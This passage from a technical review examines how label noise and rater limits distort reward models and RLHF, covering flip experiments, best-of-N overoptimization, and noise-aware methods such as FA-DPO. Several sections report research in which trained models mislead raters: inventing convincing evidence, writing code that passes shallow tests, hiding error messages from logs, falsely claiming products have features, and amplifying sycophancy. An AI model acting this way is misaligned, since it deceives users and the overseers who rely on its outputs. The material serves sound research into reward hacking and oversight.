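Wu (2026) found the same pattern in HH-RLHF in *Aligning to Illusions*. Flipping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, which a routine check would probably miss. The average score gap halved when 16% of labels were flipped for a small model and 33% for a larger one. As the labels became less informative, the small model also relied more on length, an easily seen feature, and the correlation between length and its scores rose from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30% flips.

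Even uniform noise can lower scores more on hard tasks. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced 25% of the labels with random ones, equivalent to flipping 12.5%, the average score on RewardBench was still 80%. Scores fell most on reasoning and difficult chat questions, while safety scores held up well.

#### The effect on win rates

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how errors in preference labels affect the trained model. They treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, added errors to those labels, and trained a smaller model on them with DPO. They then used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model.

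Below 30% noise, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, but with completely random labels it made the model worse.

With a fixed amount of data, each further increase in label noise does more damage than the last. For a close comparison, a flip probability of ε multiplies the number of labels needed by 1 / (1 − 2ε)², which is about 3 at 20%, 6 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

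Gao, Alon and Metzler compared three types of noise: random flips, choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and normally distributed errors in the scores. They found that all three did similar harm at the same overall rate, and concluded that the rate matters rather than the type. This doesn't refute the claim that the location of errors is crucial, because the experiment didn't test the kind of noise that can change the order of responses. Two of the types put more errors on close comparisons, but all three leave the better response more likely to win in every pair, and none makes one response harder to judge than another of the same quality.

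They also tried to limit the damage. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model generally didn't help, but filtering out low-confidence pairs helped with some types of noise.

### Errors concentrated on hard items

Random labeling errors don't depend on the content of the responses, so they cancel out over many similar pairs. But when raters' errors consistently favor the more fluent of two long proofs, the reward model learns to favor fluency too.

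The two situations can look almost identical in an ordinary test. Suppose 80% of comparisons are easy, 20% are hard, and 15% of all labels are wrong. A flexible model with enough data will predict the majority choice on each kind of pair.

| | Errors spread evenly | Errors concentrated on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on easy pairs | 15% | 5% |
| Wrong labels on hard pairs | 15% | 55% |
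| Wrong labels overall | 15% | 15% |
| Model matches new labels from the same raters | 85% | 87% |
| Model picks the truly better response | 100% | 80% |

The model with the concentrated errors gets every hard pair wrong, but it scores 2 points higher against new rater labels because raters make the same mistakes in the test data. A developer needs gold labels on hard pairs to detect these errors.

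Experiments that flip labels at random also start from data that already contain errors. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the labels in HH-RLHF only about 63% of the time. When a model stays accurate after another 30% of labels are flipped, it may have kept what it learned from errors that raters shared.

In Wu's experiment, reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. Both tests flipped the same number of labels, so it clearly mattered which ones were flipped, but the direction of the result is puzzling. Labels on the closest pairs should be nearly arbitrary already, so reversing them should do little harm. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that reversing the fifth of the same dataset with the lowest margins helped. Until someone explains this difference, Wu's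 experiment is weak evidence that errors on close pairs are the most harmful.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels according to response length instead, so that they favored shorter responses. When at least 20% of labels were flipped this way, a training method designed to resist noise did worse than ordinary DPO. A method that passes a test with random flips can therefore still fail when errors follow a visible feature. This concern also applies to losses that estimate each item's error rate.

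### What agreement filters remove

Dropping pairs on which raters disagree removes many arbitrary labels, but it can also remove evidence about qualities that raters find hard to judge. Suppose answers differ in formatting, which raters judge easily, and in correctness, which they have trouble judging. Better formatting adds 2 to the perceived gap between answers, and being correct adds 0.5. The developer keeps a pair only if at least 85% of raters agree.

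| Better formatting | Correct answer | Raters who choose A | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both | 88% | Yes |
| A | A only | 92% | Yes |
| A | B only | 82% | No |
| Neither | A only | 62% | No |

The better-formatted answer wins in every remaining pair, because the filter has removed the pairs that differ only in correctness and those in which the correct answer has worse formatting. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs gets no signal to reward correctness independently of formatting, although 62% of raters preferred the correct answer when formatting was equal.

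Lin and colleagues saw signs of this when they filtered too strictly. Results generally worsened once they kept less than about half the data. The researchers suggest that the reward model had learned an overly simple preference.

Selective DPO has a similar drawback in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Mistral 7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. The other three models also scored lower, though by only 1 to 6 points. Gao, Li and colleagues say Mistral's score fell because the filter had removed many mathematical examples and because the model often gave a correct answer in the wrong format. When they kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, its score rose to 28.6%.

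A looser agreement threshold has a different problem, because it can accept shared errors as reliable labels. If the developer in the example keeps pairs with at least 75% agreement, the training data again includes the third row, where 82% of raters chose the well-formatted wrong answer.

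## What happens when a model is optimized against the distorted reward

An accuracy test measures how often a reward model picks the better of two typical responses. Training instead pushes the AI system toward whatever responses score highest. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and overrating plays a larger part as training pushes harder for high scores.

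The simplest way to optimize against the distorted reward is best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses to a prompt. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, but it changes the AI system itself.

### Why high scores contain errors

The best-looking of several options usually looks better than it is. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a 1969 auction of leases in Alaska, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. Each winner had probably overestimated what the lease was worth.

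*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of this effect when true qualities and errors are normally distributed:

average overestimate of the winner = (1 − h) · σ · m

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h is the share of their variance that reflects true quality, and m is the average highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 draws m is 1.77, and for 64 it is 2.34. If σ is 1 and h is 0.5, the highest-scoring of 16 responses is overrated by 0.88 on average, and the highest-scoring of 64 by 1.17.

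The winner's true quality also rises, by h · σ · m, so picking it is still the right decision. When errors are normal and equally large for all responses, the scores exaggerate the gains from search, but more search still helps.

Unequal errors complicate this. *Decision System Engineering* cites a result that an evaluator choosing from two groups will choose too few from the group with reliable scores if they ignore that the other group's scores are noisier. The result reverses if the evaluator first shrinks noisy scores toward the average.

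A reward model can show either pattern, depending on how much data it has. Suppose raters compare each response with several reference answers of middling quality. Good responses are 2 units better than the references and bad ones 2 units worse. As before, β is 1 for responses that are easy to check and 0.25 for hard ones. The last two columns show how many responses would earn a top record.

| Kind of response | Number | Win 3 out of 3 | Win at least 24 out of 30 |
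|---|---|---|---|
| Good, easy to check | 100 | 68 | 94 |
| Bad, easy to check | 900 | 2 | 0 |
| Good, hard to check | 100 | 24 | 3 |
| Bad, hard to check | 900 | 48 | 0 |

With three comparisons each, two thirds of the hard-to-check responses with a perfect record are bad. If the reward model scores responses by their records, training will promote these bad responses along with the good ones. With 30 comparisons each, the bad responses no longer have perfect records, but nearly all the good responses that are hard to check lose theirs too. These good responses win only 62% of the time, so they receive the same penalty as response B in the Borda count examples.

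Optimization shifts toward bad responses that are hard to check when data is limited, and away from good responses that are hard to check when data is plentiful. In practice, reward models are seldom trained on the same response twice, but they combine information from similar responses, so which effect is stronger probably depends on the number of similar examples.

### When more search makes the result worse

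*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out when best-of-N sampling stops helping. How well the sampling works depends only on how good the responses are at each rank of the reward model's scores, and a larger N gives more weight to the top ranks. At N = 64, about half of the chosen responses come from the top 1% of scores, where a reward model can be inaccurate even if it is accurate overall.

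If the highest-scoring of N responses is chosen, and each score is the true quality plus an error that doesn't depend on quality, the effect of increasing N depends on how the errors are distributed. With normally distributed errors, a larger N always improves the chosen response on average. If extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, the chosen response eventually becomes no better on average than a random one as N grows.

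Noise can do more damage when its spread depends on the response's true quality. Gui and colleagues prove that if the errors are normally distributed with such a spread, best-of-N sampling with a large enough N selects responses of whatever quality has the widest spread. If bad responses have the widest spread, best-of-N does worse than choosing at random.

For example, suppose half of all responses are good, with a true quality of 1 and an error with standard deviation 0.5. The other half are bad, with a true quality of 0 and an error with standard deviation 2. This could happen if correct proofs are easy to recognize but flawed ones vary greatly in how convincing they look.

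| Scores above | Good responses that reach this | Bad responses that reach this | Share of these that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% | 66% |
| 1 | 50% | 31% | 62% |
| 2 | 2% | 16% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.003% | 7% | 0.05% |

This reward model scores the good response higher in 69% of pairs of one good and one bad response. Mild selection raises the share of good responses from 50% to 66%, but strong selection leaves almost none. If the good responses had the wider spread of scores, strong selection would leave almost only good ones. Selection favors responses with noisy scores, which is harmful only when those responses are worse.

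Gui and colleagues confirmed this in best-of-N simulations with up to 512 responses per prompt. When noise increased with quality, the largest N gave the best results in all six settings. When noise decreased with quality, results clearly got worse beyond some N in four of the six settings, and in the worst of these, best-of-N did worse than picking a response at random. One of the failing reward models still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

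Such failures were rare with real reward models. Gui and colleagues examined 65 pairs of tasks and reward models, with 32 responses per prompt, and found failures only in code generation. This is reassuring for moderate search, but results with 32 responses are weak evidence of what happens at N = 1,000. Reinforcement learning can also lead to responses that the starting model would almost never write.

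In a separate test on mathematics problems, one reward model scored answers without seeing the questions. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at N = 256. There was no clear drop when the researchers masked the question but kept the usual conversation format, so the unfamiliar format was probably at least part of the cause.

### Label noise in AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) provide early experimental evidence in *AlpacaFarm* that noisy labels make optimization backfire. As a cheap substitute for human raters, they used 13 simulated ones, each a language model with its own instructions. They also reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate human inconsistency.

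In one experiment, researchers trained reward models on comparisons of responses to 10,000 instructions, then optimized a 7-billion-parameter model against them. With either human labels or noisy simulated labels, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model rose at first and then fell, even as its reward kept rising. This pattern, known as overoptimization, didn't appear when a single GPT-4 rater supplied all the labels, although that rater agreed with the human majority about as often as another human did (65% versus 66%).

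To find what caused overoptimization, Dubois and colleagues varied the two sources of noise separately and tested the reward models with best-of-N sampling. Without random flips, win rates kept rising with N, whether there was one simulated rater or 13. Adding flips to the single GPT-4 rater seemed enough to cause overoptimization, though the effect was strongest with both flips and 13 raters. When they compared flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, overoptimization first appeared at 25% and generally grew with the flip rate.

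These flips were equally likely on every comparison, so with unlimited data they would not have changed the order of the responses. The harm must therefore come from having too few comparisons to average them out. The experiment supports the part of the argument about limited data, but it didn't test whether noise does more damage when it is concentrated on hard comparisons.

Noise also reduced what the model gained from training. Human judges preferred the starting model to the older OpenAI model 44% of the time. After reinforcement learning, they preferred the trained model 43% of the time with the noisy simulated labels, 50% with the single GPT-4 rater and 55% with human labels. Human labels gave the best result despite being noisy, perhaps because the human raters and judges had similar tastes. Both groups were the same kind of crowd workers, so errors they shared wouldn't show up in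 this comparison.

### How optimization amplifies a shared bias

Optimization amplifies systematic error more directly, because no luck is involved. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate how much a trait spreads when the reward favors it. Let p be the share of the starting model's responses that have the trait, and let the gap be the difference in average reward between responses with and without it. When optimization is weak,

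change in the share ≈ p · (1 − p) · gap / τ

where τ is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If half of the responses agree with a user's mistake, the gap is 0.2 and τ is 0.5, then training raises that share to about 60%. If only 5% agree with the mistake, the share rises to about 7%. A small bias thus has the most effect where the starting model is undecided, and raters may often struggle with the same questions.

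Under strong optimization, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses is a less reliable guide to which will become more common. A few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can make agreement more common even if correction earns a higher reward on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggested or insisted on a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had a higher average reward on 30–40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the others.

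The experiment confirms that a bias in the reward predicts which way the model's behavior shifts, but it doesn't show where the bias came from. Raters may have preferred agreement, or the reward models may have been unable to tell which answer was correct.

### Raters with a few minutes to check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models against rewards that resembled quick human judgments, then tested whether people could still find the models' mistakes. Their paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, appeared at ICLR in 2025.

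One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens and take roughly 15 minutes to read. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The gold labels came from readers without a time limit. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

Wen and colleagues used three training rewards:

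- For the first reading setting, a reward model imitated human verdicts on similar arguments.
- For the second, a general reward model had learned from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote for the better of two AI responses.
- For programming, the model got a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests.

The programming reward came from a pilot study in which raters wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average, nearly all of them simple. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.59, close to the correlation between different raters' verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness and human ratings (0.49). It therefore reflected mainly what raters could check.

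After training, 35 people with reading or teaching experience judged the answers to the QuALITY questions. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training, and raters in both groups earned more for correct verdicts. "False positives" in the table are wrong outputs that raters accepted as correct.

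| Setting | Rater error before training | Rater error after | False positives before | False positives after | Increase in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

After training, the share of outputs that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more correct. In the first reading setting, raters did worse than random guessing. The false-positive rates are based on roughly 100 wrong outputs per model, so each increase is uncertain by several points but too large to be due to chance. The evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten raters, though error rates rose for nine of them.

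Carelessness doesn't explain the increase. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after training. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. These programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote, but only 27% of the tests in APPS. The starting model's program failed the rater's first test, but passed 58% of the tests in APPS.

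The arguments on the reading task also became harder to fault. The starting model sometimes defended one answer and then switched to the other. The trained model argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions again. The models became more accurate, and false positives rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the effect.

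### The dispute over the reading results

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found two problems in the original paper's code that the paper had not mentioned. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, so the model lacked the information to answer most questions. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so they couldn't check whether an argument was true.

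A model in this position can't earn more reward by being right more often, so it can earn more only by becoming more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code with the general reward model, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the paper. But the trained model had learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time. The starting model from the original project already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

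A follow-up experiment repeated only this setting, with fixes. It used a newer model that could read a whole story, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

A further run used the newer model and the reasoning step, but again with the shortened stories and the reward model that wasn't given the story. Accuracy was much lower than with full stories, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text accounts for much of the lost accuracy, and the decline in accuracy in the original setup must also have depended on the older model or the lack of a reasoning step.

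The original researchers stand by their conclusion. They reply that popular training software often shortens long inputs, and that developers with less computing power than the leading laboratories still face this limit. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They also call their system a "model organism", a deliberately simplified case for studying a problem, and accept that people may disagree about whether its behavior counts as unintended.

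The reply reasonably defends studying raters who can't check, but is less convincing on whether the setup was realistic. The raters in the study could at least search the passage, while the reward models were given none of it. The stories were also shortened for the model being trained, which has nothing to do with the limits of human raters. The paper had presented its results as a product of standard practice, and many later papers cited it that way.

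Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so they haven't shown that raters would have judged the corrected model's answers more accurately. A more accurate model could still be more persuasive when it is wrong. They also didn't rerun the task-specific reading setting, which had the same missing information.

The programming result is more credible. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. They didn't re-run this setting either, but they said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. The two-test reward has the weakness the experiment was meant to study, because it rewards a program for passing simple tests whether or not the rest of it works. The evidence that RLHF can make errors harder for people to find now comes mainly from this setting, which used ten student raters.

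### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general theory of optimization when raters lack information. In its setup, an AI agent carries out a task and the rater sees only part of what happened, such as a log file. The rater assigns a probability to each possible course of events and judges the work by its average value, weighted by those probabilities. The rater otherwise follows the choice formula perfectly. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns this apparent value instead of the true value.

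For any piece of work, the rater's overestimate is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, and the underestimate is the amount by which it falls short. Averaged over everything an agent does,

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

Now compare the agent that is truly best with the agent that looks best. If they differ, the second has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. It must therefore cause larger overestimates, smaller underestimates, or both. Lang and colleagues prove this for cases where the same events always look the same to the rater, and name the two failures:

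- **Deceptive inflation:** the agent looks better than the best agent because raters overestimate it more.
- **Overjustification:** the agent lowers the true value of its work while reducing raters' underestimates, for example by spending effort on making good work visible.

Neither definition requires any intention to deceive.

#### Hiding faults

In the first example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. For illustration, a successful installation is worth 4, a failure with a visible error is worth −2, a failure with a hidden error is worth −4, and not trying is worth 0. Half of all attempts succeed. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that it failed and the agent hid the error, and an 80% chance that the agent never tried.

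| Action | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 1.6 |
| Don't install | 0 | −0.8 |

Training favors hiding errors, although showing them is better. A more suspicious rater would prevent this. With these values, showing errors looks best to a rater who thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 50%.

#### Paying to make good work visible

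In the second example, the rater's suspicion of empty logs causes the problem. A successful installation leaves nothing in the log unless the agent chooses a detailed log. Suppose success is worth 4, or 3 with the detailed log because it is a nuisance to read. A failure always leaves an error message and is worth −1, and not trying is worth 0. As before, half of all attempts succeed. The last two columns give the apparent value when the rater thinks an empty log has a 10% or a 50% chance of meaning success.

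| Action | True average value | Apparent value, suspicious rater (10%) | Apparent value, trusting rater (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with the normal log | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Install with the detailed log | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Don't install | 0 | 0.4 | 2 |

The suspicious rater's feedback trains the agent to produce needlessly long logs, while the trusting rater's feedback trains it to do nothing. No level of trust leads to the best action, because doing nothing looks exactly like success and never produces an error message. Telling raters to be more skeptical can therefore replace an agent that does nothing with one that produces needlessly long logs.

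#### What better modeling could recover

A developer who knows what raters believe can account for those beliefs in the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases based on their two examples. Ordinary RLHF led to a suboptimal action in all four, and the corrected method led to the best action in three.

Even knowing exactly what raters believe is sometimes not enough to infer their preferences from their choices. In the first example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors. The developer therefore can't infer from any number of comparisons how much worse raters would consider the version with hidden errors.

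*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simpler approach for cases where the rater understands everything they see but doesn't see everything. The developer trains the reward model only on what the rater saw, instead of the full record. Otherwise the model can link a rater's approval to events the rater never knew about.

Lang and colleagues study raters who have no access to some of the information. A rater with ten minutes to read a long program is in a similar position, since most of the code is effectively hidden. But that rater chooses which parts to read, and the theory doesn't model this choice.

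### Tests with hidden information

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the concern in *RLHS* with a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products. A larger language model played the customer, who had to ask the assistant about those features. It judged the assistant right after deciding what to buy, before learning whether the product met the customer's needs.

As training went on, customers' satisfaction rose while the true value of their decisions fell below zero, meaning they would have been better off buying nothing. The assistant had learned, for example, to claim that a television had the resolution a customer wanted when it did not.

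The researchers then recruited 200 people to use either this kind of assistant or one that had learned from ratings given after customers found out what they had bought. True value is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, depending on its price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
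| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally, so a developer who relied on immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured what an assistant told customers about the cheapest product. Before training, the assistant claimed that the product had the desired feature in 11.8% of cases where its information showed that it did not, and in 20.9% of cases where the information was missing. After training on immediate ratings, these figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%. The assistant's claims also became much less closely tied to its beliefs, as estimated from its answers to multiple-choice questions, so losing track of the facts does not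 fully explain the change.

These results are strong evidence for deceptive inflation when raters can't check claims at all. They are weaker evidence about ordinary training, because language models supplied the training feedback and the customers could get information only from the assistant. A rater who can check some claims will catch some false ones, and neither study varied how hard the claims were to check.

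## Reward models that let the error rate vary

The standard formula gives every comparison with the same quality gap the same error rate. Researchers have tried to fix this by letting one of three quantities vary from one comparison to the next: β, the flip probability ε, or a spread attached to each response.

| What varies | Chance that a rater picks A over B | Can most raters be wrong about a pair? |
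|---|---|---|
| β, by rater and comparison | σ(β · (r(A) − r(B))) | Only if β is negative |
| Flip probability ε, by comparison | (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p), where p = σ(r(A) − r(B)) | Yes, if ε is above one half |
| Spread s, by response | Φ((μA − μB) / √(sA² + sB²)) | No |

The formulas also differ when the gap is very wide. With a β of 0.25, raters still choose correctly 99% of the time when the gap reaches 20, whereas flips keep accuracy below a fixed limit however wide the gap is.

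### A β for each rater and comparison

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, make β a function of both the rater and the two items compared. Each rater has a specialty, described by a center c, and β falls along a bell curve as the comparison moves away from it:

β = a · exp(−‖b · (g − c)‖²)

Here g describes the two items, b sets how narrow the specialty is, and a is the highest value β can take. A comparison between items from two different specialties can have a low β for every rater.

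In a test of this, four simulated raters compared clips of a program learning to balance a pole on a cart or to make a two-legged figure walk. When the program picked a rater at random for each comparison, its average final score was 396 for balancing and 259 for walking. When it always asked the rater with the highest β, the scores were 756 and 890. The improvement in walking is far too large to be chance. The improvement in balancing is less certain, because the scores varied widely across only five runs.

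The researchers gave the program each rater's β, so it didn't have to work out who the experts were. It used β only to choose the rater and fitted the reward with the usual formula. The experiment therefore shows the value of sending comparisons to the right person, but not that a reward model can learn β from the choices. Daniels-Koch and Freedman say their preliminary attempts at this suggest it is difficult.

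An older model from crowdsourcing does estimate reliability from the labels themselves. Whitehill, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced GLAD for combining image labels from people of unknown skill. It gives each rater an ability and each item an ease:

P(label is right) = σ(ability · ease)

In GLAD, a rater with an ability of 2 is right 95% of the time on an item with an ease of 1.5, but only 60% of the time on one with an ease of 0.2. The model estimates the raters' abilities, the ease of each item and the true labels together, based on which raters agree with each other. This requires several labels per item, whereas most reward datasets have one. Ease can't be negative, so if nearly everyone prefers a fluent but flawed proof, GLAD will treat the comparison as easy and the majority as right.

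*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies a similar idea to reward models. Its model multiplies the reward by a scale that depends on information about the rater, and the scale can be negative for raters who tend to prefer worse responses. The developer must estimate both the scale and the reward from the same choices.

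### How FA-DPO estimates flip probabilities

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) treats each label as the result of two steps. The rater first forms a preference that follows the Bradley–Terry formula, and then something such as a distraction may reverse it. Flipping-aware direct preference optimization (FA-DPO), the method the paper proposes, gives each comparison its own error rate ε.

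Let p be the probability, according to the language model in training, that the recorded preference is the one the rater intended. The label can come about in two ways: the rater intended it and no flip occurred, or the rater intended the opposite and a flip did occur. The total probability is

P(recorded label) = (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)

and the training loss is minus its logarithm.

To predict ε, the method puts six features of the pair into a logistic formula:

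- the average length of the two responses and the difference between their lengths
- the average log-probability that the language model gives the responses, and the difference between them (a low probability means high perplexity, which often marks text that people find hard to follow)
- the average implicit reward of the responses and the difference between their rewards, known as the margin

None of these features depends on which response the rater chose, so a long pair gets the same ε whether the rater was right or wrong.

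#### The weight on each label

In ordinary DPO, a label pushes the model with a weight of 1 − p. FA-DPO changes the weight to

weight = (1 − p) · (1 − 2ε) · p / [(1 − 2ε) · p + ε]

The weight equals the probability that the rater intended the recorded label, minus p. By Bayes' rule, that probability is (1 − ε) · p divided by the total probability above. The table shows the result for a label that is likely under the model and for one that is unlikely.

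| ε | Chance that the rater intended the label, if p = 0.7 | Weight if p = 0.7 | Weight if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 84.5% | 0.145 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 50% | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | 21% | −0.49 | −0.09 |

When ε is 0.5, the label carries no information and has no effect on training. Above 0.5, the weight is negative, so training pushes the model toward the response the rater rejected.

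#### Alternating updates

FA-DPO has to learn ε and the language model at the same time, and each depends on the other. Training goes as follows:

1. The language model starts with ordinary DPO on the noisy labels.
2. With the language model held fixed, the method adjusts the formula for ε to make the recorded labels more probable.
3. With the formula for ε held fixed, it adjusts the language model using the weights above.
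4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 on new batches of data.

The method also has a warm-up, which trains the formula for ε before the alternation begins. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize individual wrong labels, so an early model is better than a later one at identifying labels that are likely wrong.

Xu and colleagues prove two results about this procedure. If ε is correct for every comparison, training on the noisy labels leads to the same model as training on clean ones. If the language model's preferences are correct, the formula for ε converges to the right one. Because each result assumes that either ε or the preferences are already correct, neither guarantees that the method will find both.

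Replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε also leaves the likelihood unchanged. For a group of similar pairs, the labels therefore fit "people prefer the longer answer" as well as they fit "people prefer the shorter answer and every label is reversed". The starting point of training can determine which explanation the model learns, which may be why the warm-up matters so much. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97–99% with the warm-up and 77–85% without it.

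### Tests of FA-DPO

In the main experiments, Xu and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on two datasets, UltraFeedback and HH_Golden. HH_Golden is a version of Anthropic's dialogue data in which the chosen and rejected responses are very easy to tell apart. They flipped up to 40% of the training labels and measured accuracy on test pairs without added flips.

| Dataset and method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
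|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO | 68% | 62% | 59% | 55% | 52% |
| UltraFeedback, best method other than FA-DPO | 71% | 66% | 62% | 57% | 54% |
| UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | 73% | 67% | 70% | 71% | 71% |
| HH_Golden, ordinary DPO | 99% | 94% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| HH_Golden, best method other than FA-DPO | 99% | 97% | 88% | 74% | 62% |
| HH_Golden, FA-DPO | 99.6% | 99% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

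The flips hardly affected FA-DPO, and it did similarly well with two larger models. On HH_Golden, ordinary DPO's accuracy fell by roughly one point for every additional 1% of labels flipped, a much steeper fall than Shen and colleagues found with random flips. The fall was steeper because these flips followed visible features of the responses, so the model learned them along with everything else.

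The researchers chose the flips in a way that suited their method. A logistic formula with random starting weights, using the same kinds of features as FA-DPO, gave each pair a flip probability. They adjusted the formula to produce the desired number of flips, then reversed every label with a probability above 0.8. The errors were therefore confined to a recognizable group of pairs in which every label was wrong, and a method that can identify that group and reverse its labels recovers nearly everything. To make the test harder, the researchers let FA-DPO use only the length features, but it was still fitting the right type of formula.

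Real raters are unlikely to be so predictable. If they are wrong on 40% of long pairs, a formula based on length can at best give all those pairs an ε of 0.4, which reduces the influence of every label on them without identifying the wrong ones.

The experiments provide very little evidence about errors made by human raters. Only the runs without added flips test how FA-DPO handles naturally occurring errors. On UltraFeedback, its accuracy was 2 points higher than that of the next-best method, but its answers won no more often than those of ordinary DPO (66.9% against 67.0%). UltraFeedback's labels also came from an automatic scorer, not human raters. On HH_Golden, ordinary DPO already scored 99%, which left almost no room for improvement.

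### A distribution of scores for each response

In the paper with the Borda count theorem, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which treats noise as a property of the response. The reward model outputs a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. The method has two versions.

The mean-and-variance version outputs an average μ and a spread s. If a rater chose A over B, the loss is

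loss = −log Φ((μA − μB) / √(sA² + sB²))

The categorical version fixes a set of evenly spaced scores and outputs a probability for each. The predicted chance that A wins is the total probability of all score pairs in which A's is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. It can represent a response that half of raters find excellent and half find worthless, which a single bell curve can't.

The mean-and-variance version would fix the earlier example, in which response A outscored B although B was better and won most of their direct comparisons. For any two responses, this version gives the higher average to the one that wins more than half of their direct comparisons. With enough data, B would therefore get a higher average than A, along with a large variance.

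The spread also gives a measure of how much of the variation in scores comes from the responses themselves:

r² = (variance of the averages) / (variance of the averages + average squared spread)

For A, B and the poor response C in that example, r² is 0.11, and nearly all of the noise comes from B. Unlike uncertainty caused by having too little data, this noise would remain even with unlimited comparisons.

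Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, where raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. People supplied all the labels, and the researchers flipped none of them. The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. The method had detected that the combined labels followed conflicting criteria, although the training data didn't show which task each label came from. The categorical version showed the same pattern, with values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the values depend so much on the assumed shape of the reward distribution, r² is more useful for comparing datasets than as an absolute measure of noise.

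They also used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer and counted how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one.

| Reward model trained on both kinds of label | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
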